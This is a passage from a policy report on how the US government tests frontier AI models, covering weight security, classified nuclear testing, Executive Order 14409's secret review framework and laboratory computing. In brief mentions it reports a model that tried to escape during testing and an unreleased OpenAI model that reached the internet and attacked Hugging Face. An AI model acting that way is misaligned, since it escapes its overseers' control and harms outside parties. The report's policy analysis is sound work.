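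A center would disclose somewhat less to the public than a federal agency, because a contractor's own files generally fall outside FOIA unless an agency obtains or controls them. A center might be able to keep raw test logs private, while an official at CAISI would have to claim an exemption to withhold the same logs. Developers would like this, but journalists and outside researchers would find it harder to check the center's work.

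### What the government has promised developers

In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes their main terms:

- CAISI can test models before and after release, and do other research on them.
- Evaluators from other agencies may take part.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments.
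- CAISI and the developers share information, and any improvements to products are voluntary.

NIST added that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. The announcement doesn't mention who holds the weights, when CAISI must delete a developer's data, or who pays if something leaks.

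Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires safeguards when developers give the government access to a covered frontier model. The safeguards must keep the model confidential, protect the developer's intellectual property, guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, and limit how officials use and disclose what they learn. The order lets the agencies decide which safeguards are appropriate. It creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a developer would have to rely on whatever agreement it signed.

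Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm with many technology clients, warns that the order "places a pre-release copy of a frontier model in federal government hands", which makes strong safeguards critical. But the order itself calls for "access", which a developer could provide without giving anyone a copy.

The order limits that access to 30 days, reportedly cut from 90 in earlier drafts. A shorter period exposes the model for less time but also limits testing. Thirty days is about 21 working days, which is still long by current standards. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

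### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights need more protection than most company secrets. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights could avoid that cost, run the model for less than half a cent per thousand word fragments (at 2024 prices), and use it without restrictions or monitoring.

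RAND defined five security levels based on which attackers a system could probably stop, and listed measures for each. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Multifactor authentication, few copies of the weights |
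| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

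A center secured to SL5 would be hard to work in. RAND's measures for that level include protection equivalent to what top secret intelligence receives, and hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers. Staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

A cross-industry task force has begun turning the fifth level into a detailed standard. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft would put the weights in an enclave inside an isolated network, with a physical limit on how fast data can flow out. Frontier models take up terabytes, so even a successful intruder would need a long time to copy one. At a limit of one megabit per second, for example, copying a single terabyte would take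 about three months.

The draft also requires staff to test and sign all code before it runs in the enclave. That would suit a fixed set of tests, but it would slow down researchers who write a new experiment every day.

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was "currently not possible", but by August 2026 it was more optimistic. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for running finished models at that level, which RAND believes could be built now with proven technology. The design limits connectivity, keeps software fixed and tightly restricts physical access, so it wouldn't suit most commercial uses. Testing finished models is one of the few uses that could work within those limits, although tests that involve retraining might not.

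Nobody has shown that a facility built to these standards would withstand a determined state. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 report disagreed about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best attackers.

### An isolated facility and a common standard

The Federation of American Scientists proposal for CAISI+ calls for a small, isolated SL5 facility for the most sensitive work and national laboratory computers for the rest. The proposal argues that some evaluations need full access to the weights, so CAISI+ would have to host the model. Without a secure enough facility, CAISI+ could not host weights "without introducing unacceptable risks of model theft" and would have to give up those evaluations.

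The memo is right that a second copy gives thieves a second target, but its rule may be too strict. IFP notes that no commercial AI data center is close to SL5, so the developer's own copy is also vulnerable, and a thief will go after whichever copy is easier to steal. Requiring the government to protect its copy at least as well as the developer does, and to delete it promptly, would let some of those evaluations start before anyone finishes an SL5 building.

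IFP recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, CAISSI and FFRDCs such as RAND agree on common guidelines for protecting weights at SL4 or SL5. They would then test the guidelines in a government facility, possibly with hardware donated by AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers. IFP cites RAND's estimate that a proof of concept would cost $37-50 million and a full-scale version $277-345 million. The proof of concept alone would cost roughly four to five times CAISSI's maximum earmark.

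A developer could also move a dangerous model's weights to the facility in an emergency, and the facility could hold a model that tried to escape during a test. IFP mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that got onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Some work on a standard has begun. At a July 2026 workshop run by NIST (2026), CAISI presented a framework for data center security and RAND presented a standard for SL3. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published the same month, analyzes threats to AI data centers and gaps in existing protections. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing standards don't adequately protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

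### Where to keep the weights during a test

**Weights stay with the developer.** Testers visit the company or connect to its computers, so nobody makes a new copy. This is the safest option for the weights, but the company could watch the testers work, learn their secret questions, and train its next model to pass. Testers would also have to trust that the model they were testing was the one the company planned to release. And they couldn't bring classified questions to an ordinary office.

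If a developer moved its model weights to a national laboratory, the government would control the computers, so it could use classified questions, retrain the model and repeat a disputed test on the same version. But the developer would have to trust the laboratory's security, and security failures at Los Alamos show that even a nuclear weapons laboratory can lose secrets. After the test, the laboratory would have trouble proving that it had deleted every copy of the weights.

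The developer and the testers share control of an enclave. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the testers supply encrypted questions. Special hardware decrypts both in a part of its memory that even the computer's operating system can't read. The hardware then produces a signed proof that it is running the agreed code, as Anthropic explains in a paper on the technique. If the design works, neither side sees the other's secrets.

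In March 2026 CAISI agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data that its owners keep private, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Charnock and colleagues report that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once, and that privacy tools of this kind need to become more efficient for large computations. Thiergart and colleagues say that makers of commercial AI chips don't design them to resist physical attack, so an enclave would still need a guarded building. Testers who wanted to look inside the model would have to write that into the agreed code in advance, because the hardware disables ordinary debugging tools.

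| Arrangement | New copy of the weights? | Can testers hide their questions from the developer? | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay with the developer | No | Not reliably | Routine tests and exploratory research |
| Weights move to a national laboratory | Yes | Yes | Classified tests, retraining, containing a dangerous model |
| Jointly controlled enclave | Yes, but encrypted | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Repeated tests with secret questions |

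Both CAISI and a dedicated center could use any of these arrangements. A center inside an existing national laboratory would start with guards, secure buildings and staff used to handling secrets, but CAISI could use the same laboratory through an agreement with the Energy Department. A new center at Commerce would have to build or borrow a secure site, as would CAISI+.

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would require developers to hand over their weights on request. It sets no security standard for storing them and no deadline for returning or deleting them. Wilson Sonsini's warning concerned a voluntary scheme with a 30-day limit, and the same objection would apply with much more force to a compulsory scheme that could collect every leading developer's weights in one department. Congress could meet much of that objection by letting developers comply through a secure enclave and allowing the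 department to take a copy only when a test could not work any other way.

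## Security clearances and classified testing

To learn whether a model would give real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know whether the model's answers are right, and the right answers are classified. A tester without access to them might see that a model described a warhead in detail, but couldn't tell whether the design would work. The questions may be classified too, since a good list of them would show a weapon builder which steps are hard.

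### Restricted Data and who may see it

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls this kind of knowledge Restricted Data. The term covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers describe Restricted Data as "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, while most government information becomes classified only when an official classifies it.

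Taken literally, this rule could apply to a chatbot's output. If a model worked out an accurate weapon design from public physics, its answer might be Restricted Data, and a company that stored or shared it in an ordinary office might be breaking the law. Courts have barely tested the idea. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. An AI company still has good reason to let the government do the most sensitive tests.

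A person needs both a security clearance and a work-related reason to see Restricted Data. The Departments of Energy and Defense have separate clearances:

| Clearance | Department | Ordinary secrets it covers | Restricted Data it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Energy | Up to Secret | Confidential, the lowest level |
| Q | Energy | Up to Top Secret | All levels |
| Secret | Defense | Up to Secret | Up to Secret, with a special briefing for weapon design |
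| Top Secret | Defense | Up to Top Secret | All levels, with the same briefing |

Q and Top Secret clearances require similar background checks, so someone who has one can often get the other without a second full investigation. Staff at the Department of Commerce, or at a center it sponsored, would ordinarily need a Department of Energy clearance to see Restricted Data.

A contractor also needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that an organization can be trusted with classified information. Investigators check whether foreigners own or influence the organization, and its senior managers need their own clearances. A federal agency or another cleared contractor has to sponsor the organization for a facility clearance, because it can't apply on its own. It then needs approved rooms and computers. The most sensitive intelligence work takes place in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping,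 and staff can't bring their phones inside.

In 2025 the Defense Department's security agency took about eight months on average to process a new Top Secret clearance. It was reducing its backlog, so the wait may now be shorter. An interim Secret clearance can be granted within weeks, but it doesn't give access to Restricted Data. New staff could do unclassified work while they waited, but leading developers might release several models in that time.

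### The nuclear tests of Claude

The best public example of classified testing is the National Nuclear Security Administration's work with Anthropic. In April 2024, the agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later moved to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

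After a year of testing, the two sides began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic describes how they did this without exchanging all their secrets:

1. The agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with the company.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. The company generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, so that it didn't have to show the government its users' conversations.
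4. The agency checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the program.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the tests used more than 300 prompts, so probably only about 80 were harmless.

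Eighty prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a 1 in 11 chance of getting 80 in a row right. If only one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were a real attempt at misuse, that classifier would raise about 30 false alarms for every real one.

Anthropic saw false alarms once it began monitoring some of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current affairs. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

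The published figures measure how well the classifier recognizes a dangerous subject, not how much Claude could help someone build a weapon. Only people with the right clearances could check a finding about how much it could help. But the project shows that cleared experts can turn some of their secret knowledge into a tool an uncleared company can use, and they did it without a new institution.

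### The interagency task force

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, also set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to share this kind of expertise between agencies. Its founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The NSA joined as part of the Defense Department, and the Energy Department brought in ten national laboratories. Pacific Northwest was one of them (PNNL, 2024).

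The task force's members planned to develop tests and assess models together in areas including nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The task force continued after the change of administration, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described CAISI as the "central hub" for testing models across the government and said the task force would pass its findings to national security agencies. The presentation listed cyber, chemical and biological tests under CAISI's national security evaluations, but not nuclear tests. The nuclear agency probably still handles those itself, since it has the necessary knowledge.

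The government therefore wouldn't need a new center just to bring the laboratories and NIST's testing office together. However, the task force is a coordinating body, and the participating agencies may have more urgent work for their staff. A center with its own budget could pay laboratories for a fixed amount of testing time, as could NIST if Congress gave it the money.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

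Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, made classified testing a larger part of federal AI policy, but only for cyber capabilities. Several of its provisions are about defending computer networks. One required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where the government and companies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE.

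The order's section on frontier models gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, in consultation with NIST and White House officials, to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, it would let a developer:

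- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", with protections for the company's secrets;
- help choose the partners, which would get early access partly so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait longer than that. The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or permit to release a model.

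Developers can decline to provide early access, but they can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA can test any model once it is on the market, but testing one before release would normally require the developer's help. In August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026).

A secret threshold makes it hard for companies to plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it can on most federal standards. A foreign developer may also face trouble in its home country for giving its model to an American intelligence agency.

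The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, with no new money, and leaves the resources for building the benchmark unclear. The report also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

The Energy Department isn't among the agencies that lead the testing, and nuclear weapons knowledge would add little to a test of hacking ability. Liu's proposal to use defense FFRDCs as assessors fits the order better than a plan based on the nuclear laboratories would.

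### A framework that only companies have seen

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but it wouldn't publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

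Most of the known details come from people briefed at meetings with companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

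Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, but it leaves less time to fix any problems. It also misses risks that arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally.

In September, a later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during internal tests that July. The participating companies were also working largely from memory of the framework.

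The government can also use compulsory measures. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) states that the bureau relied on export-control powers it had never before used to control access to a model. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. After this episode, developers may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

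*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. It also reported that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article names neither the models nor its sources, so it is hard to know whether officials gave orders or strong advice. If the account is right, the review is now close to the licensing system that the order says it doesn't create.

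### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarianism in the United States, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury.

In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen and that companies excluded from the program can't find out why. The group requested the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal authority for the review, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. It also asked the court to speed up the release, partly because developers were putting out new models every few weeks or months.

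The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them:

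| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A May draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cites for its legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

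The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. Withholding the framework under that exemption is hard to reconcile with the White House official's comment in August, unless someone classified the framework later or the official was wrong. No court ruling on the withholding had become public by early December.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed, asks the administration to publish the White House AI framework. It argues that keeping the framework secret could reduce public trust in the government.

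Officials could publish much about their reviews without revealing how they test. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) compares the framework with older export controls, which set public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy recommends publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the possible outcomes, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed and for how long. A developer could also appeal, and it could release its model after the review period ended unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

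These suggestions would make sense whoever ran the tests. A center's staff would work for a contractor, but that wouldn't allow it to publish classified results, and its sponsor could keep unclassified results private too. An institute inside the government can also stop reporting publicly, as CAISI did.

### What the laboratories can do that others can't

The nuclear weapons laboratories have cleared staff, secure buildings and people who have spent their careers working on weapons. That weapons expertise is the hardest of the three to reproduce elsewhere. The government could build a secure room for another organization within a year or two, but it has few places to find experts who can tell whether a model's advice on a warhead is sound.

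Much of the equivalent knowledge for cyber tests is at the NSA, and few other agencies know as much about breaking into networks. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models for dangerous behavior, which is too sweeping given the nuclear agency's work on Claude.

The main drawback of secrecy for AI testing may be that clearances require citizenship, which rules out many foreign-born researchers until they become citizens. In rare cases, the Defense Department can give a noncitizen limited access to some classified information, but not to Restricted Data. On a team where only some members have clearances, the people who understand the model best may be unable to see the most important results.

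Clearances slow hiring and make some jobs less attractive. A machine learning researcher would have to wait months for a clearance, leave their phone outside secure rooms, and get permission before publishing related work. Classified computers can also be frustrating to use because staff can't simply download the newest testing software.

The greatest scientific drawback of classified testing is that outsiders can't check the results. Tests of AI models often go wrong in ways their designers miss, and other researchers can find the mistakes when the tests are public. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the public shouldn't have to accept judgments about AI on "institutional faith". A second cleared team could repeat an important test, but both teams might share the same assumptions.

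Keeping only part of each test secret could reduce these burdens. Uncleared researchers could build the software, test it on harmless engineering problems of similar difficulty, and publish their methods. Cleared experts would then use the same software with the secret questions. They could also check whether scores on the public problems predict scores on the secret ones. If so, later models might need the classified test only when they did well on the public one.

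### Whether a new center would inherit any of this

Being an FFRDC would give a new center at Commerce very little advantage in obtaining clearances. Its staff would need the same clearances as civil servants. Its operator would also need a facility clearance, which a federal agency like NIST does not need, so the center would start slightly behind NIST's own testing office.

Choosing an operator that already does classified work could partly offset a new center's disadvantage. MITRE, for example, does such work for the Defense Department, so it could move cleared employees to the center and perhaps lend it secure rooms, though it couldn't supply a team of nuclear weapons designers. A university without classified programs would have to obtain both the cleared staff and the rooms from scratch.

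A center inside Los Alamos or Lawrence Livermore would have most of what it needed on the first day. But it would be a new program at an existing laboratory, sponsored by the Energy Department and competing with weapons work for the same experts. The department could create such a program without founding a new FFRDC.

Much AI testing doesn't require security clearances. Researchers can study deception, weak safeguards and many kinds of hacking with tests that are public or confidential but unclassified. A center could do that work with a staff of citizens and noncitizens, and pay the laboratories or the NSA to run the classified tests.

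The center would still need a few cleared researchers from the beginning. If a laboratory reported that a model was dangerous and the center's own tests had found nothing, someone at the center would need a clearance to read the classified report and find out why the results differed.

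## Computing: national laboratory supercomputers and commercial GPU clusters

The national laboratories also have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but they built the largest ones for big scientific calculations that users plan months ahead. Most AI tests need a modest number of recent chips at short notice, so the supercomputers are a weaker reason to test AI there than they first appear.

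### Three jobs with different needs

AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so the estimates below assume a model with one trillion weights, also called parameters, stored at one byte each. They also assume a recent GPU rents for $4 an hour.

Testing a finished model is usually the cheapest job. Suppose a hacking test has 500 tasks, the model tries each one ten times, and each try uses a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). At $10 per million tokens, a plausible average price for a leading model, the 5 billion tokens would cost $50,000, and the developer would supply the chips. Imitating a well-funded attacker costs more. A thousand copies of the model working for a week at 50 tokens a second each would use about 30 billion tokens, or about $300,000 worth.

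A tester who has to host the model needs enough memory for its weights, which take up one terabyte here. One server with eight 180-gigabyte GPUs is enough, since it has 1.44 terabytes. If it processed 5,000 tokens a second across all conversations, the 5 billion tokens would take about 12 days. Sixteen such servers, or 128 GPUs, would finish in under a day.

Experiments on a model's internals need more memory. Recording internal signals adds only moderately to the cost of running the model, but retraining the whole model is harder because the usual method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, which would fill 89 of the same GPUs before any data is loaded, so 128 GPUs is close to the minimum. Less demanding methods train only a small set of added parameters, and they are often good enough to find out whether a model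 has an ability that its safeguards hide.

Training a model from scratch can be cheap or far beyond any center's budget. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a small model with 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training data needs about 2.1 × 10²² operations. At 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, that is about 14,600 GPU-hours, or $58,000, and 128 GPUs would finish in five days. UK AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained several models of about this size in 2025 to test whether removing dangerous biology from the training data made a model safer.

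Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. At $4 per GPU-hour, that would cost $124 million, and a center with 512 GPUs would need almost seven years to finish the training. Such a center could study how training affects small models, but it couldn't reproduce a frontier model to check a developer's account of how it was made.

### What 128 to 512 GPUs would cost

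The Federation of American Scientists memo on CAISI+ cites other researchers' estimate that a cluster for verifying and evaluating frontier models would need only 128 to 512 state-of-the-art GPUs. At $4 per GPU-hour, renting 128 GPUs for a full year (8,760 hours) would cost about $4.5 million. Prices vary with the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract, so the table also shows costs at $2 and $6. The table's two larger clusters are comparisons from the memo: an early version of Colossus, which belonged to the AI company xAI, and the cluster that trained Llama 3.1.

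| Cluster | GPU-hours a year | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour | At $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GPUs | 1.1 million | $2.2 million | $4.5 million | $6.7 million |
| 512 GPUs | 4.5 million | $9.0 million | $17.9 million | $26.9 million |
| Llama 3.1, 16,000 GPUs | 140 million | $280 million | $561 million | $841 million |
| Colossus, 200,000 GPUs | 1.75 billion | $3.5 billion | $7.0 billion | $10.5 billion |

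The smaller cluster fits the "millions of dollars a year" that the Federation of American Scientists expects its National AI Laboratory to spend on computing. The larger one probably doesn't, and at $4 per GPU-hour it would cost more than CAISSI's maximum earmark of $10 million. Even so, 512 GPUs are only about 0.25% of the size the memo gives for Colossus, and the largest clusters have grown since.

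A government tester therefore doesn't need a supercomputer as large as the ones developers use. Computing would also be a fairly small part of a well-staffed center's costs. Employing 50 researchers at $300,000 each would cost about $27 million with overhead, six times as much as the smaller cluster at $4 an hour.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a standard Energy Department supercomputing facility costs $400-600 million to build, and that Oak Ridge's main computing facility costs about $200-300 million a year to run. These costs are a good reason for the center to share the department's machines if they suit its work.

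### The Energy Department's machines

The department's three largest machines are El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, was the world's fastest supercomputer until China's LineShine displaced it in June, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). But TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on calculations with 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for precise simulations. AI models tolerate much less precision, and developers now often run them with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to save time and memory.

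| Machine and laboratory | Chips | Shortest floating-point format | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 39,424 AMD MI250X | 16-bit | In use |
| Aurora, Argonne | About 63,700 Intel Max | 16-bit | In use |
| El Capitan, Livermore | More than 43,000 AMD MI300A | 8-bit | In use, for classified work |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | 4-bit | Installed in 2026 |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 4-bit | Delivery planned for 2026 |
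| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell, as announced | 4-bit | In development |
| Mission and Vision, Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 4-bit | Planned |

Lux is the most useful of the installed machines for AI testing. It is the first large addition to the department's computers for the Genesis Mission, and AMD shares the cost. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Lux, lists its speed as 20 exaflops (20 quintillion calculations a second) with 8-bit numbers and 0.317 exaflops with 64-bit numbers. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one eight-GPU server could hold two copies of the trillion-parameter model.

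The same model would be harder to run on Frontier. Each of its 9,856 servers, or nodes, has four MI250X chips with a total of 512 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*. The chips can't calculate directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers. Converting the weights to 16 bits would double their size to two terabytes, so one copy would need at least four nodes, and probably five.

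The Nvidia machines at Argonne would suit most American developers better. According to gentic.news, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said in May that Equinox would have "the same GPU, the same software" that people use to build AI. Solstice is much less certain. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, the department promised 100,000 GPUs, but Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, found it unclear who was paying or where the machine would be located. In July Argonne described both systems as "still in early stages of development".

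The NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, plans two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission for classified work and Vision for open research (NNSA 2026). Oak Ridge National Laboratory says a larger AMD machine called Discovery will follow there in 2028.

These plans have to compete with commercial demand. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that November's list of the 500 fastest supercomputers had the fewest new systems in 33 years because AI data centers were taking the hardware. When the Energy Department wanted chips quickly, it made an agreement with the cloud company Oracle that included immediate access to commercial machines with recent Nvidia GPUs, before Argonne had built anything.

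### How users get time

Most time on Frontier and Aurora goes to scientists who win it in a competition. The largest program, Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE), awards up to 60% of the time, usually in blocks of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. On Frontier, 500,000 node-hours equals about 228 GPUs running all year, which is within the range for an evaluation cluster.

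An evaluation team could apply to INCITE, which accepts proposals from federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories. But it might be turned down, because INCITE looks for research that less capable computers couldn't handle, and most AI tests could run on a few rented servers.

INCITE's timetable is worse. OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027* (2026) lists a proposal deadline of June 15, 2026, with awards in November and access from January. A team that met the deadline would wait about six and a half months for access, while one that missed it would probably wait until January 2028, when the model it wanted to test might be long out of date.

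| Route | Share of time | When users can start | Difficulty for confidential AI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% of Frontier and Aurora | January each year | Outside reviewers judge proposals, which can't contain proprietary information |
| ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) | 10-30% of four machines | July each year | Projects can't require a proprietary user agreement |
| Director's discretion | About 10% | Any time, after approval | Mainly for preparing larger projects |
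| Paid use of Lux | Up to half of Lux | Any month | Large minimum purchase |

The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, the second program in the table, favors research that serves the Energy Department's mission (insideHPC, *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals*, 2025). The department's Office of Science makes a limited exception for industrial projects, which may keep some work proprietary if they release a meaningful set of results. A developer might accept that condition for a general study of testing methods but not for tests of its next model.

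Discretionary time is the most flexible of the free routes. INCITE (2025) describes the reviews as continuous, and OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* explains that an internal council and outside referees approve each request. An evaluation team could use this time to check whether its software works on the machine, but relying on discretionary time for a permanent testing program would be risky.

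According to a Department of Energy document, user facilities are open to people of any nationality and free to those who intend to publish, but users must pay the full cost of proprietary work. An agency that tested an unreleased model and kept the results secret would presumably have to pay. It would also be sharing the machine, which has only moderate security, with outside scientists.

The paid half of Lux avoids most of these problems, because OLCF lets proprietary projects begin in any month and run from six months to five years. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours every six months, equivalent to running about 40 nodes, or 320 GPUs, continuously. This is again within the range the CAISI+ memo cites. At the commercial price of $4 per GPU-hour, six months would cost $5.6 million, but the department charges its own user facility rate, so the actual cost could be quite different.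 Paid projects would still run at Lux's moderate security level, which is unsuitable for classified questions or the most dangerous models.

### Batch queues and models on demand

A team that has been awarded computing time may still have to wait for the machine when a test is ready. On a typical supercomputer, users write a script that requests a number of nodes for a set time. A scheduling program called Slurm starts the job when those nodes are free and stops it when the time runs out. This works well for a climate simulation that can save its progress and continue the next day.

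AI testing is less predictable. A tester may read a model's answer and want to ask a better question immediately. An agent trying to break into a practice network may need the model and dozens of virtual target computers to stay available for days. Commercial clusters keep copies of the model loaded, send each question to a free copy and add more copies when demand rises. Lux supports both approaches because it has Slurm as well as Kubernetes, a common program for running continuous services.

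Argonne has built an AI inference service that researchers use much as they would a commercial one. *ALCF Inference Service* (Salim, 2026) describes it as always on, with interfaces compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so existing software can connect with few changes. Its hardware includes 64 recent Nvidia GPUs in the Minerva system and 2,688 Nvidia GH200 chips in the Tara system.

The service still has two limits that a testing program would quickly notice. It was to offer about 35 models but keep only about 10 loaded at a time, according to Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*, so someone who wants another model joins a queue. As of August, staff were also still improving how the service delivers long answers piece by piece, which Salim calls critical for keeping agents from timing out.

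The models are also all open-weight, and the general-purpose ones in Salim's list come from American and French developers. An evaluator could use the service to develop a test on OpenAI's open models, but would have to ask Argonne to add the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in order to repeat CAISI's assessment of it. The service offers no leading closed models.

### Why a frontier model is hard to move

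A developer would have to do more than copy its model's weights to Lux. The weights need software that divides the calculations among thousands of processors, and engineers tune that software to particular chips. Programs written for Nvidia's CUDA system need changes to run well on AMD's ROCm or on Intel's tools. Google's models would need work even on Equinox, because Google develops them on chips it designs itself.

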